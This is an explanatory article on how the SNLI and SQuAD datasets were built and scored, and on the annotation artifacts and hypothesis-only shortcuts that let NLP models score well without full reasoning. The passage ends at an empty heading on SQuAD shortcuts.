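# SNLI, SQuAD and robustness: what models learn from large sets of independently written examples

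## What are SNLI and SQuAD, and how were their examples written?

SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, 2015) and SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, 2016) are large sets of English examples for training and testing programs that process language. Researchers at Stanford University built each one by paying crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, to repeat a short writing task many thousands of times.

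Both datasets became standard tests in the field, and in 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave the SQuAD paper a Test-of-Time award for its lasting impact. The datasets are also central to the study of robustness, which means staying correct when an input is altered or comes from a different source. Models (here, programs that learn a task from examples) scored high on new SNLI and SQuAD examples, but often failed when someone changed an example slightly or took the text from elsewhere. The way the workers wrote the examples partly explains these failures.

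### Natural language inference and the SNLI task

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another, the premise. In one SNLI example, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". Anyone who accepts the premise should accept the hypothesis, so the correct label is *entailment*. A hypothesis that must be false given the premise is labeled *contradiction*, and one that could be true or false is labeled *neutral*.

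Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, partly because earlier datasets for this task were small. The main hand-labelled ones had fewer than a thousand examples each, and a larger one, SICK, had 4,500 for training.

Contradiction was also hard to define. Take the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". If they describe the same sinking, they contradict each other. If they describe two sinkings, both can be true. Neither assumption works for every pair. Only universal statements could contradict each other if sentences were never assumed to describe the same event. But if they always were, a sentence about a judge's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict one about somebody's lunch, because the two can't be the same event. Bowman and colleagues avoided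 this problem by tying each pair to a single photo, so a worker could assume that both sentences referred to the same dog.

The premises were captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos of everyday scenes. Crowdworkers had written those too, and the captions describe the scenes quite literally. For SNLI, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw a caption but not the photo. The task was to write three new captions:

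- one that was definitely a true description of the photo;
- one that might be true;
- one that was definitely false.

The instructions included an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". A definitely true alternative was "There are animals outdoors". "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, since the dogs could be puppies chasing a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" was definitely false, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

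The original caption became the premise and each new caption became a hypothesis. The label came from the request, so a sentence that a worker wrote as definitely false was labeled a contradiction. Each original caption therefore yielded three examples, one for each label, and the labels were about equally common.

Workers had a lot of freedom within this format. Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length and accepted bare phrases as well as full sentences. They used a help page to warn against shortcuts such as reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had tried. The hypotheses averaged 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the premises. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, or roughly 230 each. Researchers later found that some of the workers' writing habits revealed the labels.

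To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues sent about 10% of the pairs to four more workers each, who read the two sentences and chose a label themselves. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, the researchers restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. Each checked pair then had five labels, including the writer's own, and any label chosen at least three times became the *gold label*, the answer that counts as correct. About 98% of the checked pairs received a gold label, and 58% were unanimous.

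Those figures leave a fair amount of doubt about individual pairs, since about four in ten drew at least one dissenting vote. *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the Stanford NLP Group's web page for the dataset, includes one such pair. The premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three workers voted neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the pair counts as neutral. In 6.8% of the checked pairs the majority disagreed with the person who had written the hypothesis, and another 2% had no majority. Nobody checked the other 90% or so of the dataset in this way. If the checked pairs are typical, about one in eleven of the unchecked labels would not win a majority.

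Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, examined 100 SNLI test pairs by hand and judged that 47 required common-sense knowledge, such as knowing that people make snow angels by playing in snow. But the choice of captions limited what SNLI could cover, because captions of single scenes contain almost nothing about the order of events or what people believe. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extended the method to ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the ten kinds appear in its training data, so researchers can test a model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text.

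### Extractive question answering and the SQuAD task

Extractive question answering means selecting a stretch of words from a passage as the answer to a question. One SQuAD passage defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the phrase and see that "under" introduces a cause rather than a place.

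Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, started from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest by PageRank, a score computed from the links between pages. They drew 536 of these at random, split them into paragraphs, and removed pictures, tables and paragraphs of under 500 characters. That left 23,215 paragraphs. (Some shorter ones survive, because the researchers adopted the length rule midway, according to Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, who later repeated the whole procedure.)

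To write SQuAD's questions, workers went through articles one paragraph at a time. Their target was five questions per paragraph in about four minutes, or three or four questions if five were not possible. They typed each question into a box and then highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered it. Above every paragraph, Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged workers to ask hard questions and reminded them to avoid the paragraph's own wording. They also disabled copying and pasting from the text. They paid $9 an hour and admitted only workers in the United States or Canada with a long record of accepted work. The workers wrote 107,785 questions, about 4.6 per paragraph.

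Highlighting made the answers easy to mark, because every correct answer is a run of words from the paragraph. It also excluded questions whose answers would have to be put into new words. About a fifth of the answers are dates or other numbers, a third are names, and another third are ordinary noun phrases such as "property damage". Almost every question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can assume there is one. A 2018 version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the passage does not answer, but "SQuAD" usually means the original.

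Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each question they set aside for testing. These came from other workers, who saw the question and the paragraph but not the first answer. Of these questions, 2.6% were marked as unanswerable by at least one of the additional workers.

### Held-out tests, accuracy and F1

During training, a program adjusts a model until its outputs fit the correct answers to a set of examples. A high score on those examples proves little, because the model may have memorised them. Bowman and colleagues, for example, trained a fairly simple classifier that used individual words and word pairs as clues. It labelled 99.7% of its SNLI training pairs correctly but only 78.2% of new ones.

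Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts before they start. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use a smaller development set to compare versions and choose settings. They compute the final score on a held-out test set, which is collected in the same way but not used in training. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs, and no caption from Flickr30k appears in more than one of the three sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided SQuAD by article and used about 80% of the articles for training. The usual version has 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues never published the test questions, so other researchers have to submit their programs for scoring.

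A held-out test set shows whether a model can handle new captions or new articles, but not much more, because the same pool of workers wrote the test and training examples, using the same kind of text and instructions.

SNLI is scored by accuracy, the percentage of test pairs that a model labels correctly. With three equally common labels, random guessing gives about 33%. Pairs without a majority label do not count toward the score.

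SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one of the workers' answers. The *F1 score* gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the worker's answer is "monsoon trough" and the model selects "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the model's answer has four words, and two of them are in the worker's answer, so its precision is 2/4 = 0.5. Both of the worker's words are in the model's answer, so its recall is 2/2 = 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

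F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The answer scores 67 out of 100 for F1 and 0 for exact match. If several workers answered the question, the score uses only the worker's answer that matches best. The dataset's F1 score is the average over all questions.

The two people who gave the monsoon answers really disagreed. Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by marking one worker's answers against the others', which gave 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1 on the test set. Few of the mismatches were real disagreements about the answer, and most arose because people stopped highlighting at different points. The 86.8 therefore underestimates how well people can read the passages. When Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 SQuAD questions themselves, after practising on 500 others to learn the expected style, they did much better than the original workers. A model can therefore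 beat the published human score without reading the passages better than a careful person would.

### What "independent examples" means

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, observed that researchers had built nearly all large language datasets, including SNLI and SQuAD, by working out how to write one example and then repeating the process. They called the results *independent* examples, because workers write each one from scratch instead of editing an existing example into several close variants. A dataset of independent examples is sometimes called a "single-example dataset", where "single" refers to the procedure for writing one example, which workers repeat many times.

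SNLI fits this description, although workers sometimes wrote a hypothesis by editing its premise. Williams and colleagues found that 2.5% of SNLI hypotheses differ from their premise only by deletions, and 1.6% by a change to a single word. But workers did not alter a finished pair of premise and hypothesis to make another pair. The three hypotheses for a caption have different labels, but they are usually quite different sentences, as in the example with the animals, the stick and the couch.

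The examples are not independent in the stricter, statistical sense, which requires that knowing one tells you nothing about another. In SNLI, at least three hypotheses normally share a premise, and Flickr30k has five captions for every photo. *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) traces some 565,000 SNLI hypotheses to about 158,000 captions of only 31,783 photos, or nearly 18 hypotheses per photo. According to *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning* (2018), the training and test sets were split by caption, without regard to photo. A test premise can therefore describe the same scene as a training premise, in somewhat different words.

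SQuAD's questions cluster even more visibly, with up to five on a paragraph and about 200 on an article. This makes a small difference between two scores harder to trust, because the usual margin of error assumes independent questions. For a model that gets 90% of 10,000 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, lists SQuAD among the tests for which this formula is wrong. If a model tends to get all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, five questions on one passage carry less information than five on separate passages. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions that share a passage. He gives no figure for SQuAD, but on DROP, another reading test, with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error from 0.44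 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another test, it added only about 10%.

Examples written by the same worker are also related. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that just 380 people had written the 402,517 MultiNLI examples they examined, and that one person had written 9.6% of them. Adding the writer's identity to a model's input raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so a writer's identity carries some information about the label. The effect on MultiNLI was modest, and the model often did about as well on examples by writers who were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, a much smaller set of science questions by 84 writers, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points on examples by such writers. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. Splitting SNLI by caption and SQuAD by article does not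 ensure this.

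## Why did researchers expect large datasets of this kind to be enough?

By 2015, neural networks were becoming the usual models for language. They start with few assumptions about grammar or meaning, so they have to learn nearly everything from examples. Bowman described the goal of SNLI as building the first high-quality NLI dataset large enough to be the only training data for such models. Reading comprehension researchers had the same problem.

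### Earlier datasets were too small or too artificial

Most of the small hand-labelled NLI datasets before SNLI came from a series of contests called the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges. Reading tests were hardly larger. One from 1999 had 600 questions for children in third to sixth grade. MCTest, from 2013, had 2,640 multiple-choice questions on 660 short stories written by crowdworkers. Rajpurkar and colleagues considered both tests realistic and difficult, but too small to train a flexible statistical model.

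Much larger sets existed, but programs had generated the questions. For the 1.4 million questions in the CNN/Daily Mail set, a program deleted a name from a summary of a news article, and the task was to restore it by reading the article. The Children's Book Test had 688,000 questions, and the task was to fill in a word missing from the sentence that followed a 20-sentence passage. In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) doubted that guessing the next part of a story was a good test of comprehension, and noted that the news questions required only limited reasoning. In NLI, the Denotation Graph had millions of automatically labeled pairs, but Bowman and colleagues thought the labels were too unreliable for anything but extra training data. Even SICK was made partly by a program, which had left misleading patterns in it.

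Crowdsourcing let researchers collect large amounts of human writing. SNLI's training set was about 120 times the size of SICK's, and SQuAD had about 40 times as many questions as MCTest.

Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed to two precedents. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos, had driven progress in image recognition, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences hand-marked with their grammatical structure, had done the same for parsing. The comparison was a little generous, because the annotators of those datasets labelled existing photos and sentences, while SNLI workers wrote their own hypotheses and SQuAD workers wrote their own questions.

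Trischler and colleagues described more direct evidence that scale helped. BookTest enlarged parts of the Children's Book Test more than 60-fold, and an existing model trained on the larger set matched human performance on the original test. They found this impressive but also wanted models that could learn from less data.

The researchers who built SNLI and SQuAD had also considered shortcuts. A lazy way to write a contradiction is to copy the premise and insert "not", which a model can easily detect. Bowman wrote that this was somewhat common in SICK, but he found only one case among the 100 SNLI pairs he examined. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 SQuAD questions and found that every one differed in vocabulary or grammar from the sentence with the answer. Random guessing also did poorly. A 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 stretches of consecutive words, and guesses scored 4.3 F1 even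 when limited to grammatical phrases.

### What scale bought at first

The simple SNLI classifier that reached 78.2% accuracy on new sentence pairs relied mainly on individual words and word pairs. Without them, it had only general measures such as sentence length and the amount of shared vocabulary, and its accuracy fell to 50.4%. Word clues help only if the same words recur often enough, which requires a large dataset.

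Some of the clues were specific to the captions. When Bowman and colleagues trained the classifier on just 100 pairs, one of its strongest signs of entailment was "playing" in the premise together with "outside" in the hypothesis. This worked because most scenes were outdoors.

Bowman and colleagues also trained a neural network called an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The LSTM turned each sentence into a list of 100 numbers, and a second network predicted the label from the two lists. The combined model scored 77.6% on the test set, about the same as the classifier, but only 84.8% on its training pairs, compared with the classifier's 99.7%. The small gap between its training and test scores suggested that it was not just memorising and that larger networks might do better. Both models were also still improving when the training data ran out,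 the LSTM slightly faster, so more data seemed likely to help too.

All the models wrongly predicted that "A man wearing padded arm protection is being bitten by a German shepherd dog" entails "A man bit a dog".

Bowman and colleagues then tested whether the LSTM had learned anything useful beyond SNLI. They reasoned that if success on SNLI forced a network to represent scene descriptions accurately, it should be easy to adapt the network to another NLI dataset. They used SICK:

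| Training data | Accuracy on SICK test pairs |
|---|---|
| SNLI only | 46.7% |
| SICK only | 71.3% |
| SNLI, then SICK | 80.8% |

Training on SNLI first added 9.5 points, which brought the network close to the best existing system's 84.6%. But without any SICK training, the network failed. It labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, perhaps because SICK's labellers had slightly different instructions. Adaptation also failed on the third RTE challenge, where 800 training examples were too few for the network to adjust to an unfamiliar kind of text.

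SQuAD left more room for improvement. A program that picked a phrase from the sentence sharing the most words with the question scored about 20 F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a statistical model with 180 million features, mostly combinations of words and grammatical relations, which scored 51.0 (91.7 on its training questions). Humans scored 86.8. The model found the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was choosing the right words within it. Within months, other researchers had built a neural network that scored 70.3, more than halving the gap between the model and humans. Rajpurkar (2017) wrote in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* that "with a large dataset, learning can do well".

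Rajpurkar and colleagues looked for signs of shallow learning. Their model did worse as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the sentence containing the answer, while people did equally well regardless. They suggested using the size of this decline to judge whether a model was generalising in the right way, but the SQuAD leaderboard ranked models by overall score.

### What a held-out score can establish

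Researchers had a statistical reason to trust those scores. Suppose the crowdworkers went on writing examples forever, and let *a* be the percentage of all those examples that a finished model would get right. If the test set is a random sample of the examples, and nobody used it to build the model, then the test score is an estimate of *a*. With 10,000 independent test examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the score will usually be within about 0.8 points of *a*. Examples that share a photo or passage are not fully independent, which widens that margin, but the estimate is still useful.

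This reasoning applies to any model, even if nobody understands how it works. That made held-out testing very attractive for neural networks.

But the estimate is only for examples from the same process. Suppose that 95% of a dataset's examples are of a common type, which a model gets right 92% of the time, and that the other 5% are of a rarer type, which it gets right 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is:

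0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 20 = 88.4%

In a second source, the two types are equally common. The same model now scores:

0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 20 = 56%

The first score was a correct estimate for the first source, but more testing on that source would not have made it correct for the second. If another source contains types of example that never appear in the test set, the test score alone doesn't measure how well the model will handle them. The fall from 77.6% on SNLI to 46.7% on SICK was an early example of this problem.

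To hope that a model would do well elsewhere, researchers also had to assume that half a million varied, human-written examples would be too hard to get right without learning something general about language. This assumption was reasonable in 2015. Previous datasets had been too small to test it, and the first neural networks trained on SNLI had at least learned something that helped on SICK.

### Leaderboards

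The Stanford NLP Group kept a public table of published SNLI results. The best accuracy rose from 78.2% in 2015 to 86.1% by January 2016 and 93.1% in 2021. By 2017, Williams and colleagues no longer considered SNLI demanding enough, because the best model was within a few points of human accuracy, which left little room to compare models.

SQuAD's leaderboard was stricter because Stanford kept the test questions hidden and did the scoring itself. Miller and colleagues later checked whether repeated submissions had inflated the scores anyway. The best F1 score rose from 70.7 in August 2016 to 80.4 in November 2016 and 87.4 a year later. O'Brien (2018) reports in *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* that Google, Facebook, Tencent, Samsung and Salesforce all competed.

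A shared test made it easy to see which ideas worked, and any research group could use it to show that its model was better than Google's. It also gave researchers a reason to pursue gains of a few tenths of a point on one kind of question about one kind of text.

### The human-parity reports of January 2018

In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft announced that their systems had matched or beaten people on SQuAD. Under the headline "Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do", Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that Alibaba's model had answered more than 100,000 questions. That is the size of the whole dataset, and the test set has 9,533. Alibaba said it was first and that Microsoft's result became final a day later, although the leaderboard lists Microsoft's entry under an earlier date:

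| | Date | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Microsoft (r-net+) | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba (SLQA+) | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | 88.607 |

The claim was true only for exact match. On F1, both systems were more than 2.5 points behind the crowdworkers. On exact match, Alibaba's system led by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. Both leads were smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.4 points for a test of this size.

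The human score was also a weak standard. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one worker's answer only with the other workers' answers, but a model's answer could match any worker's, which gave the model one more chance. The human score also depended heavily on the details of the evaluation. The leaderboard's human scores for SQuAD 1.1, a slightly revised version of the dataset, are four to five points higher than the original ones. Trischler and colleagues, using a different method, measured human F1 at only 80.7. By that figure, a system from IBM had passed human performance a year earlier, in January 2017.

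*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gave an example of how people lost points. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". "Edinburgh" was reasonable but counted as a mismatch. Workers had about 24 seconds and earned about six cents per question.

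Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, and that SQuAD was never a realistic test of reading comprehension in the everyday sense. Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, said that even elementary school tests were harder, because they include questions about why somebody did something or what would have happened otherwise. He said that if a SQuAD question begins with "when", a model can just look for dates in the paragraph. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of neural networks, wrote in a post that The Next Web reproduced that the test showed only that machines "can highlight relevant passages in text".

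These critics were right about the headlines, but progress on SQuAD was real. In about 18 months, the best score had risen nearly 38 F1 points above that of the first statistical model. Rajpurkar said that before SQuAD, nobody could have said for certain that computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. In September 2018, a Microsoft system passed the human F1 score as well.

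### GLUE

Some researchers responded to the narrowness of single datasets by combining several. Bowman, by then at New York University, doubted in late 2017 that computers understood written English well, and wanted a broader measurement. In April 2018, he and colleagues from the University of Washington and DeepMind introduced GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine tasks with a combined score. One task was MultiNLI, and another reused SQuAD's questions in a different format. The tasks were meant to be straightforward for people, but the best models at first scored no higher than 69 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*

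That October, Google introduced BERT, a neural network trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it was trained on any particular task. A combination of several BERT models scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD, two points above the crowdworkers, and BERT soon raised the best GLUE score. GLUE made it harder to succeed with a method that suited only one dataset. But most of its tasks still had training and test examples from the same source, so a high combined score had much the same limitation as a high score on SNLI or SQuAD.

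## How much of SNLI and SQuAD can be answered without doing the task?

In 2018, three groups of researchers independently trained programs to label SNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone, and their accuracy was between 63% and 69%. A program that always gives the most common label is right on 34.3% of the test pairs. One that never sees the premise should do no better, because a hypothesis such as "Some men are playing a sport" can follow from one premise, contradict another and be neutral given a third.

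On SQuAD, a model does badly if it ignores the question or the passage, but it can often find the answer by looking for the right kind of phrase near words that the passage shares with the question.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta, Bowman and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies texts by their words and word pairs, on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. This *hypothesis-only baseline* labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text in its training data and 52.3% on other kinds, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

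The researchers called the patterns behind these scores *annotation artifacts*. These patterns come from how people wrote the examples, and they predict the label without the intended reasoning. An example with an artifact can still be good. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about people in a park, but "nobody" so rarely appears with any other label that a model can guess the label from that word.

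To find the most revealing words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero for an unrelated pair and positive if the two occur together more often than that. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. Since a third of all pairs are contradictions, the PMI is log(0.88 / 0.333), or about 0.97 with natural logarithms. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in contradictions, which gives the highest possible value, log 3 ≈ 1.10.

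Rare words can get high values by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has a count of 105 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other labels, so it no longer stands out.

The words at the top of the lists suggest how workers went about the job:

- For entailment, they include "outdoors", "outside", "animal", "instrument" and "least" (as in "at least"). Workers seem to have replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and exact numbers with vague ones.
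- Neutral hypotheses often have words such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", or a reason or purpose. These add a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention.
- For contradiction, they include "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". A sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes, and many of the photos show dogs.

The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Deleting part of the original caption is a quick way to write a true one, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

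None of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many small habits in the writing. This helps explain why Bowman's reading of 100 test pairs in 2016 did not reveal the problem. A person who reads pairs one at a time sees sensible sentences with correct labels, and the pattern appears only when a program counts words across thousands of pairs.

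### Where the clues come from

Several of these habits match the example in the workers' instructions. Its true caption, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the most typical entailment words and leaves out the number of dogs. The caption that might be true, about puppies running "to catch a stick", adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. But every worker saw the same example, so there is no comparison group, and people describing outdoor photos might well have chosen "outdoors" anyway.

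Poliak and colleagues tested how well a neural network could predict labels from the hypotheses alone in ten NLI datasets. For SNLI and MultiNLI, people had written each hypothesis to fit a requested label. For five others, people had only judged pairs that a program had put together, and programs had made the last three from datasets for other tasks. The network beat always guessing the most common label by 35 points on SNLI, 20 on MultiNLI, and between 0 and 21 on the other eight.

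This looks like evidence against asking people to write sentences to fit a given label. The comparison with the Multiple Premise Entailment dataset seems especially telling, because it also uses Flickr30k captions, but workers only judged its pairs, and the network gained nothing on it. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, found a similar contrast with a very simple word-counting classifier, which scored 63.3% on SNLI but 56.7% on SICK, the same as always answering "neutral".

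Dataset size is another possible explanation. The four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found no gain are the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, while the six with a gain all have at least 25,000. SICK's training set is also much smaller than SNLI's. The small datasets may contain fewer of these patterns, or the classifiers may have had too few examples to find them.

Data produced by programs was not always clean either. In FrameNet Plus, a program replaced one word of a sentence with a supposed synonym. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations", and the network apparently learned that bad grammar meant "not entailed". Another dataset tests, for instance, whether somebody or something in a sentence was sentient. Without seeing the original sentence, the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected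 the same claim about a campaign. It scored 86.6% on that dataset, above the best published result of 80.6% for a model that had both sentences. Poliak and colleagues point out that this success partly reflects knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the data.

Some clues could also come from individual writers. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the most productive writers of three datasets from their examples. It did this well for CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions by 132 people, and poorly for MultiNLI. As well as dropping on OpenBookQA, task accuracy fell on the other two datasets for about half of the groups of writers outside the training data, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

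Those people might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of each of the most productive writers' examples into the training data, one writer at a time. If the examples were just hard, this should not have helped much. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had benefited from learning that person's habits. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed. The study did not include SNLI or SQuAD, but SNLI had far more writers than MultiNLI, so most of the clues behind the 67% are probably habits that many workers shared rather than individual ones.

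### Language models that follow the same instructions

One explanation for shared habits is that crowdworkers were in a hurry and took the easiest route. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions, including the example with the dogs, to language models, which are not paid by the caption. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B each wrote three new captions for about a third of SNLI's training premises. The researchers dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because too many of its captions did not fit the requested label. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone:

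| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Accuracy, trained on the same writer | Accuracy, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% | 65% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers', but they could almost always be predicted from its hypotheses alone. More surprisingly, a classifier trained only on human hypotheses did much better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones (last column), so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same patterns as human ones, and to contain them more consistently.

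Like people, the models used general words for entailment and added feelings or intentions to neutral captions. They also often repeated phrases. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), reports that "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. A simple classifier using only ten words as clues scored above 60% on each model's data, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

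Words from the instructions also reappeared in the hypotheses. The example of a false caption described pets on a couch, and hypotheses containing "couch" are labeled contradiction 81% of the time in SNLI and 91% of the time in Mistral's data. In GPT-4's data, 97% of hypotheses containing "outdoors" are entailments.

These results suggest that the task itself produces much of the problem. A writer who has to turn thousands of captions into something true, something possible and something false can use a few all-purpose solutions nearly every time, and the instructions don't reward less obvious ones. But the comparison with people is imperfect. The language models handled each caption separately, so they could use a swimming pool 5,000 times without any record of the repetition, whereas SNLI's help page warned workers against reusing sentences. SNLI may also have been in the models' training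 data. Their captions shared few words with the human ones for the same premise, which rules out simple copying, but they could still have learned the style. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt. Repeating the experiment with a different example in the instructions would show how much the example matters.

### Did NLI models use these clues?

A hypothesis-only baseline proves that a shortcut exists. It doesn't prove that a model with access to both sentences takes it.

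Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into *easy* pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and *hard* pairs, which it had not. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time, DIIN, ESIM and DAM, all trained on complete pairs. Tsuchiya made a similar split with the word-counting classifier and tested two LSTM networks. One read the sentences separately, as Bowman's first network had, and the other read the hypothesis after the premise.

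| Model | All SNLI test pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| LSTM, one sentence after the other | 81.4% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| LSTM, sentences read separately | 76.8% | 87.8% | 57.8% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that most of their success came from the easy pairs. The second point only weakly supports the first, because two-thirds of the pairs are easy and any decent model would get most of its correct answers there. The gap of 20 to 30 points between easy and hard pairs is better evidence, although a pair that one classifier gets wrong may be difficult for other reasons, such as a doubtful label. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, so a model that gets 73% of them right must be making considerable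 use of the premise.

Tsuchiya also replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for an unknown word and tested the trained LSTMs again. The LSTM that processed the two sentences separately still labeled 66.0% of the easy pairs and 33.7% of the hard pairs correctly. It had clearly learned to predict labels from hypotheses. But a model that normally uses both sentences may rely on the hypothesis alone when the premise is hidden, so this test cannot show what the network did with a real premise.

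Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly by keeping the hypothesis and rewriting the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old answer. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts it. In the new premise she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. The researchers edited 300 SNLI pairs in this way, all of which a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly.

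RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 91% on ordinary SNLI pairs. On the edited pairs it averaged about 73%, while a word-based classifier that was also given both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa had mostly relied on the premise, even though its training data was full of artifacts. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the edit made a neutral hypothesis true. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details that give away their label, so RoBERTa may have used this shortcut in many of those cases.

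Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat a strong hypothesis-only score as a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets, and found that some models still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data. On SNLI, models probably used both sentences and scored higher because of the artifacts, though nobody has measured exactly how much higher.

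### Finding SQuAD answers by type and keyword

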